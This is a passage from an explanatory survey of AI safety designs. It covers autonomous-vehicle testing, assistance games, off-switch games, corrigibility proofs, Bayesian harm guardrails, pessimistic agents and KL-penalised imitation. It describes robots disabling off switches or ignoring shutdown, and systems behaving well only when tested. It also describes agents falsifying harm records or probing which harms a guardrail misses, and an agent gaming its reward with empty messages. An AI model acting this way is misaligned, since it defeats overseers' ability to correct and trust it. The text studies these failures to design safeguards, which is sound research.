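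The figure applies only to conditions like those of the test. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route, an 11.2-mile loop, about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. In the 18 months before the crash, the company recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, and none involved a car hitting a pedestrian. If someone crosses in front of a car the way the woman did once per 100,000 loops on average, there is a 61% chance that 50,000 loops include no such crossing. The loops also tested the software together with an operator who could step in, so they are weaker evidence of what the software would do when the operator was looking at a phone.

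Even a simple count can be hard to interpret. Cruise (2024) filed a law firm's report with a California regulator. The report repeats the company's statement that the San Francisco accident was its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. NHTSA later counted five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. The two counts may cover different periods or define an injury differently, but if NHTSA's injury count is correct for those miles, the estimated injury rate triples.

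People may also change their behaviour in response to the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers could become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, so a record from the first million miles might not hold for the next million. They also note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of testing. A more capable system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

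Applying test results to untested conditions requires assuming that the new conditions resemble the old ones in every way that matters. That assumption is a model of the world, usually an unwritten one. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that high-risk systems need explicit models, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but bridges are an easier case because an AI system, unlike steel, could learn what its engineers expect and change its behaviour.

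Models and tests can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Engineers can use a model to identify rare conditions that they should recreate on a test track, such as a person walking a bicycle across a dark road. They can use tests on real roads to estimate how often events excluded from the model occur, which they must know to calculate the bound. Where neither is good enough, a company can restrict the machine to conditions in which it has a track record, or keep a trained person in the vehicle.

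Some precautions work even when the model and the tests have missed the same thing. Koopman recommends that a robotaxi wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision before it moves. In San Francisco, the remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see that the car had hit someone, but the car was already pulling over. Waiting would have blocked a lane for a while, but it would probably have prevented the dragging without anyone having to foresee the accident. This precaution still depends on the remote assistant's reliability, as the wrong answer in Austin shows.

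## Safety designs built on Bayesian uncertainty

Some researchers want to use an agent's uncertainty to make it safe. One family of designs leaves the agent unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to accept correction. The other makes the agent avoid any action that at least one of its plausible theories predicts will be harmful. Both rest on theorems about ideal Bayesian agents, so, as with any other safe model, the theorems apply to a real machine only if it meets their assumptions.

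### Robots that don't know their own goal

An *assistance game* has two players, a human and a robot. Both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions and treats the human's behaviour as evidence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced the idea. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward function from behaviour, but it assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were learning from them. In an assistance game, the person can choose actions that teach the robot. Someone showing a robot which boxes are fragile might pick up the glassware first, even though the books are nearer, because that tells the robot more.

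According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the 2016 work proved that solving a single POMDP gives the best pair of strategies for the two players. That POMDP is enormous because each of its actions must specify what the human would do under every possible reward function. With four human actions and ten possible reward functions, there are 4¹⁰ such plans, about a million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the human's knowledge of the reward. The method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the human taught, and the robot earned more reward by treating the human's actions as lessons. But the human's behavior was computed as part of the solution, so the result doesn't show that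 real people would teach this way.

### Why deferring can beat acting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action with utility U for the human. It can act without asking, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. A robot with a fixed goal often has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

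Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected utility of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the human knows which case is real and never makes a mistake, the robot gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, deferring to such a human is worth

E[max(U, 0)],

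which is never less than the expected utility of acting or of switching off. It is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The robot gains for the same reason that the delivery robot gained by looking at the floor: it gets information before it commits itself.

The human's choice has to depend on U for this to work. If the switch were pressed at random half the time, as if by lightning, deferring would be worth only 1, and the robot should act. For a human who makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

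0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which beats acting only if e is below 0.4. A more confident robot is harder to correct. If it gives the good case a probability of 0.95, acting is worth 9 and deferring 9.5 − 10e, so it defers only if e is below 0.05. With equal stakes on both sides, the rule is that the robot should defer if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess.

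Sometimes a robot should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where an off switch would be irresponsible. But the same calculation can lead a robot with misplaced confidence to override a competent adult.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the probability that the human allows the action to

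1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, the human is wrong about 12% of the time when 10 points are at stake and 45% of the time when only one is. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope is how quickly the probability of permission rises with U. A correction is a human decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain or when the human has good judgement, and less reason when it has a strong opinion.

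A designer could try to keep the robot deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They point out that in their game the human is the only source of information. In the example above, deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time has an expected value of 5. If the robot could disable the switch and then find out for certain whether the action was good, the expected value would be 6, so it would disable the switch.

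### When the robot's model excludes the truth

The theorem about deferring assumes that the robot's prior includes the human's real preferences. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a single programming error violates this assumption. A safe action earns 1. A risky action either earns 2 or loses 50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. The human knows which outcome applies and can tell the robot what to do. In 10% of robots, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so these robots believe the risky action earns either 2 or 54.

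A robot with the error takes the risky action whatever the human says. In 5% of games, the robot has the error and the action is disastrous, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average reward is about −1, compared with 1.5 for robots without the error.

A shutdown command worth 0 doesn't stop the faulty robot. The robot is still uncertain, but in its model carrying on is better than shutting down under every hypothesis, so it has no reason to obey and can only interpret the command as a human error.

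Making the robot uncertain about the sign as well would repair the example, but only if the designer anticipated the error. If the robot gave a probability of 0.1 to a sign error and thought that people order shutdown by mistake 0.5% of the time, a shutdown command would raise its estimate of the probability of disaster from 0.05 to about 0.91, and it would obey. Carey argues that full protection would require the robot to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

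Carey also tried programming the robot to obey shutdown commands regardless of its beliefs. The human can then order the safe action first and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the part of the game where the command works, the faulty version avoids it. A large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down as well as faulty ones. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for shutting down succeeds if avoiding the command carries a small penalty, but fails if avoiding it brings a small reward. Carey recommends combining a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately with a design that gives the robot no incentive to remove it, though the game doesn't provide such a design.

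### How obedient a robot should be

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that robots should sometimes disobey. In their setup, a human repeatedly gives orders, and the robot infers the human's preferences from them. If the robot's model is right, its expected performance is never worse than that of a robot that follows every order. It is better unless the human is perfectly rational, because the robot can use what it has learned about the person's preferences to correct their mistakes.

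A simulated robot whose model left out features that mattered to the human obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to at first but still learned the right preferences. Designers should therefore err on the side of including too many possible preferences rather than too few.

Such a robot cannot follow some orders. For example, a delivery robot might assume that people's satisfaction either rises or falls steadily as its speed increases. The best speed would then always be the fastest or the slowest, so a robot that acts on its best estimate won't drive at medium speed, however often someone asks.

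Milli and colleagues also found that the Bayes-optimal robot can be less robust than a simpler one that ignores its prior and uses the preferences that make the human's orders most probable. If the simpler robot misjudges how reliable the human is, its estimates are only scaled up or down, which doesn't change the best action. The Bayes-optimal robot combines the orders with a prior, so the same mistake makes it give too much weight to either the orders or the prior.

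They used the simpler robot to test for missing features. For the first ten rounds, it obeys every order while checking whether it would have followed each one if it had been the first it received. A robot with a good model should almost always find that it would have. If it doesn't, it goes on obeying. In simulations this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't. Carey replies that the test can fail. A robot whose software treats two different actions as the same can predict the human's orders perfectly and still carry out the wrong action every time.

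*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether the way these agents treat shutdown is a strength or a flaw. Carey disagrees with Milli and colleagues less than this suggests, since both accept that the theorem fails if the model is wrong, and Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now. They mainly disagree about whether a robot can be trusted to detect its own errors. A shutdown mechanism that doesn't rely on the robot doing so seems better when errors could be catastrophic.

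*Human Control* (2023) later made the requirements more explicit by proving that four conditions are enough to make an agent in an assistance game shut down when it should: the agent can infer the human's values with certainty, it controls whether it shuts down, the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent knows what the human has observed. The first condition is especially demanding, because the design was meant for a robot that doesn't know the human's values.

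*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising any single fixed reward cannot meet all five standard requirements for accepting correction in every environment if some environments let it replace its reward with a higher constant. The paper instead proposes several separate objectives, strictly ranked with safety above the task. The proof assumes that the agent counts the replaced rewards as real. An ideal agent in an assistance game would not, because its goal is to achieve what the human wants. However, training a network on rewards doesn't guarantee that it will learn this goal.

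### Small errors about people

Behaviour doesn't fully determine an agent's goals, as the delivery robots with different priors and utilities showed, so a robot that infers people's preferences needs assumptions about how people act on them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how accurate these assumptions must be. They measured the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated.

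If the robot is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about how the person's actions affect the world, the method can't guarantee an error below 0.5. Misjudging how noisy the person's choices are does no harm on this scale.

The reason is that some changes to a reward function don't affect behaviour. Give each state x any number Φ(x), and add

γ × Φ(x′) − Φ(x)

to the reward for moving from x to x′. The agent receives γΦ on entering a state and loses Φ on leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of γ, the two cancel out, so the robot can't tell the original reward function from the altered one. But if the person's discount factor is really γ*, each visit to a state leaves

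(γ − γ*) × Φ.

Suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.99, the person's is 0.98, and Φ is 1,000 for some state. The two functions then differ by 10 points per visit to that state for the person, although the robot treats them as interchangeable.

This is a worst-case result. A prior that favours small rewards would give little weight to functions with huge terms that cancel out. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might help, but the designer would have to be sure that the restriction didn't exclude the true one. Their longer work, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people led to large errors, but more accurate models reduced them. Reward inference may therefore be useful in practice, but a nearly correct model of the human doesn't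 guarantee that the inferred reward is accurate.

Qiu and colleagues' Bayesian Assistant for choosing flights had this weakness, since one careless choice could rule out the user's true preferences.

### More realistic models of people

One response is to model people's limitations. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, want these models to be accurate and to apply to new situations, but note that improving one quality has often weakened the other. In a 2015 competition to predict choices between gambles, psychological models beat off-the-shelf machine learning when only 90 pairs of gambles were available for training. With data on more than 10,000 pairs, a neural network beat every existing psychological theory. A mixture of classic theories performed as well as the network with far less data.

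For new situations, Ho and Griffiths favour resource rationality, which treats people as making good use of limited time and memory. A robot using this approach could take into account that a hurried person is more likely to press the wrong button. But the experiments with gambles don't show how well any model would predict whether people will shut down a robot, and mistakes made under pressure may be the hardest to predict.

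Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid estimating what a particular person wants. They object that assistance games require a true utility function that the robot can identify, while people's goals change. Their robot instead tries to preserve people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. If C(g) is the probability that a person would achieve goal g, discounted for delay, the person's power is

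log₂ Σ C(g)².

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in total, can reach each outcome with a probability of 0.5 and has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. The objective gives extra weight to people with little power.

The probabilities C(g) can allow for people's limited rationality, but they come from a model of how people would pursue each goal, so a wrong model of human behaviour remains a problem. Heitzig and Potham derive the formulas from explicit principles and work out their implications in simple situations, but leave tests of the approach to a companion paper.

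### Letting the most cautious theory decide

A robot can know exactly what people want and still cause harm because it is wrong about the world. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it. The system has many theories about the world and assumes that one is right, but doesn't know which. If it averaged their predictions, it could miss a danger that only the correct theory predicts. If it used the highest probability of harm that any theory predicts, it would never underestimate the risk, but it would often be far too cautious. The guardrail therefore considers only theories that are still plausible given the data.

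It ranks the theories by posterior probability and counts a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory. This made-up example has three theories about an action.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 |
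| B | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The average probability of harm is 0.042, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.05 would allow the action. With α = 0.1, theory C doesn't count as plausible, and the estimated probability of harm is 0.02. With α = 0.01, theory C does count, the estimate rises to 0.60, and the guardrail blocks the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × prior probability of the true theory,

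then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. The proof uses the fact that data from the real world tend to support the true theory. Its posterior can fall by chance, but the probability that it ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ. The true theory therefore remains on the list of plausible ones.

The theorem allows dependent observations, but it requires a countable list of theories that includes the true one, and the guarantee is less useful the smaller that theory's prior is. If the prior is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, α has to be below 0.0005. If the prior is one in a billion, α has to be below 0.00000000005, so extremely improbable theories can block an action. A second theorem, for independent observations, needs no such threshold, but it holds only after some unknown amount of data. If the true theory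 isn't on the list, the posterior may settle on a theory that predicts everyday events well and accidents badly, like the hypothesis about the shortcut, which gave falls a tenth of their true probability.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten actions and at most 25 steps. The rewards depended on one of 1,024 hidden patterns, all equally likely at the start, and a reward above a certain level made the game explode. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, sometimes slightly better, sometimes slightly worse. At high values of α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5.

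Even a guardrail that used the true pattern allowed many explosions when its limit was 0.1. With a risk of 0.1 at every step, the probability of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. Designers therefore have to consider the whole period of operation when they set the limit.

The guardrail also has to learn about harm from records, which an agent might falsify. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the theory that harm is what happens to people from the theory that harm is what gets recorded. With a small enough α, both remain plausible. If tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to do it. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence against the correct theory.

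In 2025 Bengio and others proposed a larger system of this kind, *Scientist AI*. It would develop theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI agents. Having no goals would remove one reason for the system to mislead people, but the harm bound would still hold only if the prior included the truth and the posterior was approximated well.

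Neither is easy to achieve. The guardrail would probably use a neural network to estimate the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues list the network's errors as an unsolved problem. An agent that proposes many actions could learn which kinds of harm the network fails to detect. Bengio and colleagues also want to find ways to use partial theories, because a complete theory of the world would be too large to compute with. They also want to turn written descriptions of harm into events with probabilities. The tests in the small game avoided these problems because the game had an exact posterior and a precise definition of harm.

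### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with caution built in. The agent collects its most probable models of the world until they cover a fraction β of the posterior, such as 95%, then chooses the policy whose worst-case result across those models is best. Because such an agent would rarely try anything new, it can also ask a mentor to choose an action. It does so when it estimates that the mentor might earn much more than its own cautious plan would, or when every option looks worthless in the worst case.

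Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E that the agent's models are able to detect, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w,

where w is the prior probability of a particular false model. In this model, the world is exactly as it really is until E happens, and then all rewards are zero forever. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays among those that the agent considers, and the worst-case value of causing E is zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor.

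Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior keeps an agent on a bad policy with the same kind of trap. Cohen and Hutter use many imaginary punishments, one for each kind of unprecedented event, to keep the agent close to what has already proved safe. This works even against disasters the designers never thought of. But the agent can't distinguish an unprecedented disaster from an unprecedented success, and it needs a good mentor to get it past harmless novelties.

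The required β also depends on the prior. If w is one in a million, reducing the probability of causing E to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. The theorem assumes that the true world has a positive prior, and it does not rule out the mentor causing E. For their performance results, Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's possible models of the mentor include the right one.

Under these assumptions, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. It can also outperform a mentor who chooses between two familiar actions by tossing a coin. If one action earns twice as much reward as the other, the agent learns to choose it more than half the time. None of these results establishes how long the learning takes. Cohen and Hutter provide no tractable algorithm for a powerful version of the agent, so the theorem has not been tested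 on the kind of machine it is meant to make safe.

### Why imitating trusted people may not be enough

Developers often try to make an AI agent safe by keeping it close to a model of human behaviour. They first train a language model to predict what people write, then train it to earn rewards while penalising departures from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the agent's policy in place of the true probabilities and the original model in place of the hypothesis. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can fail even if the original model is an ideal Bayesian and the people it imitates are completely trustworthy.

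An imitator can't rule out everything that people would never do. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.001 to an action that no trusted person would take. An agent that always takes this action has a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9, from the imitator. Its divergence from the trusted people is infinite, but the penalty depends only on its divergence from the imitator.

The problem gets worse in novel situations. One possible rule is "behave like these people until E happens, then do whatever earns the most reward". If E has never happened, this rule fits the records exactly as well as the correct one, so their relative posterior weights depend only on their priors. A Bayesian whose prior favours short programs cannot ignore the rule, because it needs only a little extra code. If it needs 20 extra bits, it gets about a millionth of the weight of the correct rule. An agent that adopts it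 then incurs a total penalty of at most about 20 bits, or 14 in the natural-logarithm units used above, however long it keeps maximising its reward.

More data about people doesn't help much. As the data grows, simple events that had never happened before do happen, so E has to become more complicated. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The limit on the divergence therefore has to stay tight. This matters most if the reward is badly specified and the policies that get the most reward are dangerous.

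They tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an older language model much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned rewards when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral served as both the student and the imitator. They capped the total divergence over a conversation at 10 in some experiments and 20 in others.

The agent learned to send empty messages, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which was more than a real conversation earned. The first few empty messages used much of the agent's budget, but the imitator then assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing used very little. A divergence of 10 allows behaviour to which the imitator assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations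 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the original model over the agent with a budget of 20 in 89% of cases, and over the agent with a budget of 10 in 85%.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit an imitator's tendency to continue simple patterns. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian model and the agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event and then adopt a plan to maximise its reward. Cohen and colleagues left out one run with a budget of 10 because that agent had not learned to get enough reward, so the results describe only agents that were good at exploiting the reward.

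The proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a list of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.7 to the person going left and 0.3 to going right, and another assigns 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

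If the correct model is on the list, the imitator assigns zero probability to any action the person would never take. Any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is then also within that divergence of the person. To keep the correct model on the list, the threshold must be below δ times that model's prior, which is the same form of condition that Bengio and colleagues use.

No one has a practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might leave out an important possibility. Several networks trained on the same data could all give a small probability to the same bad action, and taking the lowest of those probabilities would not rule the action out.
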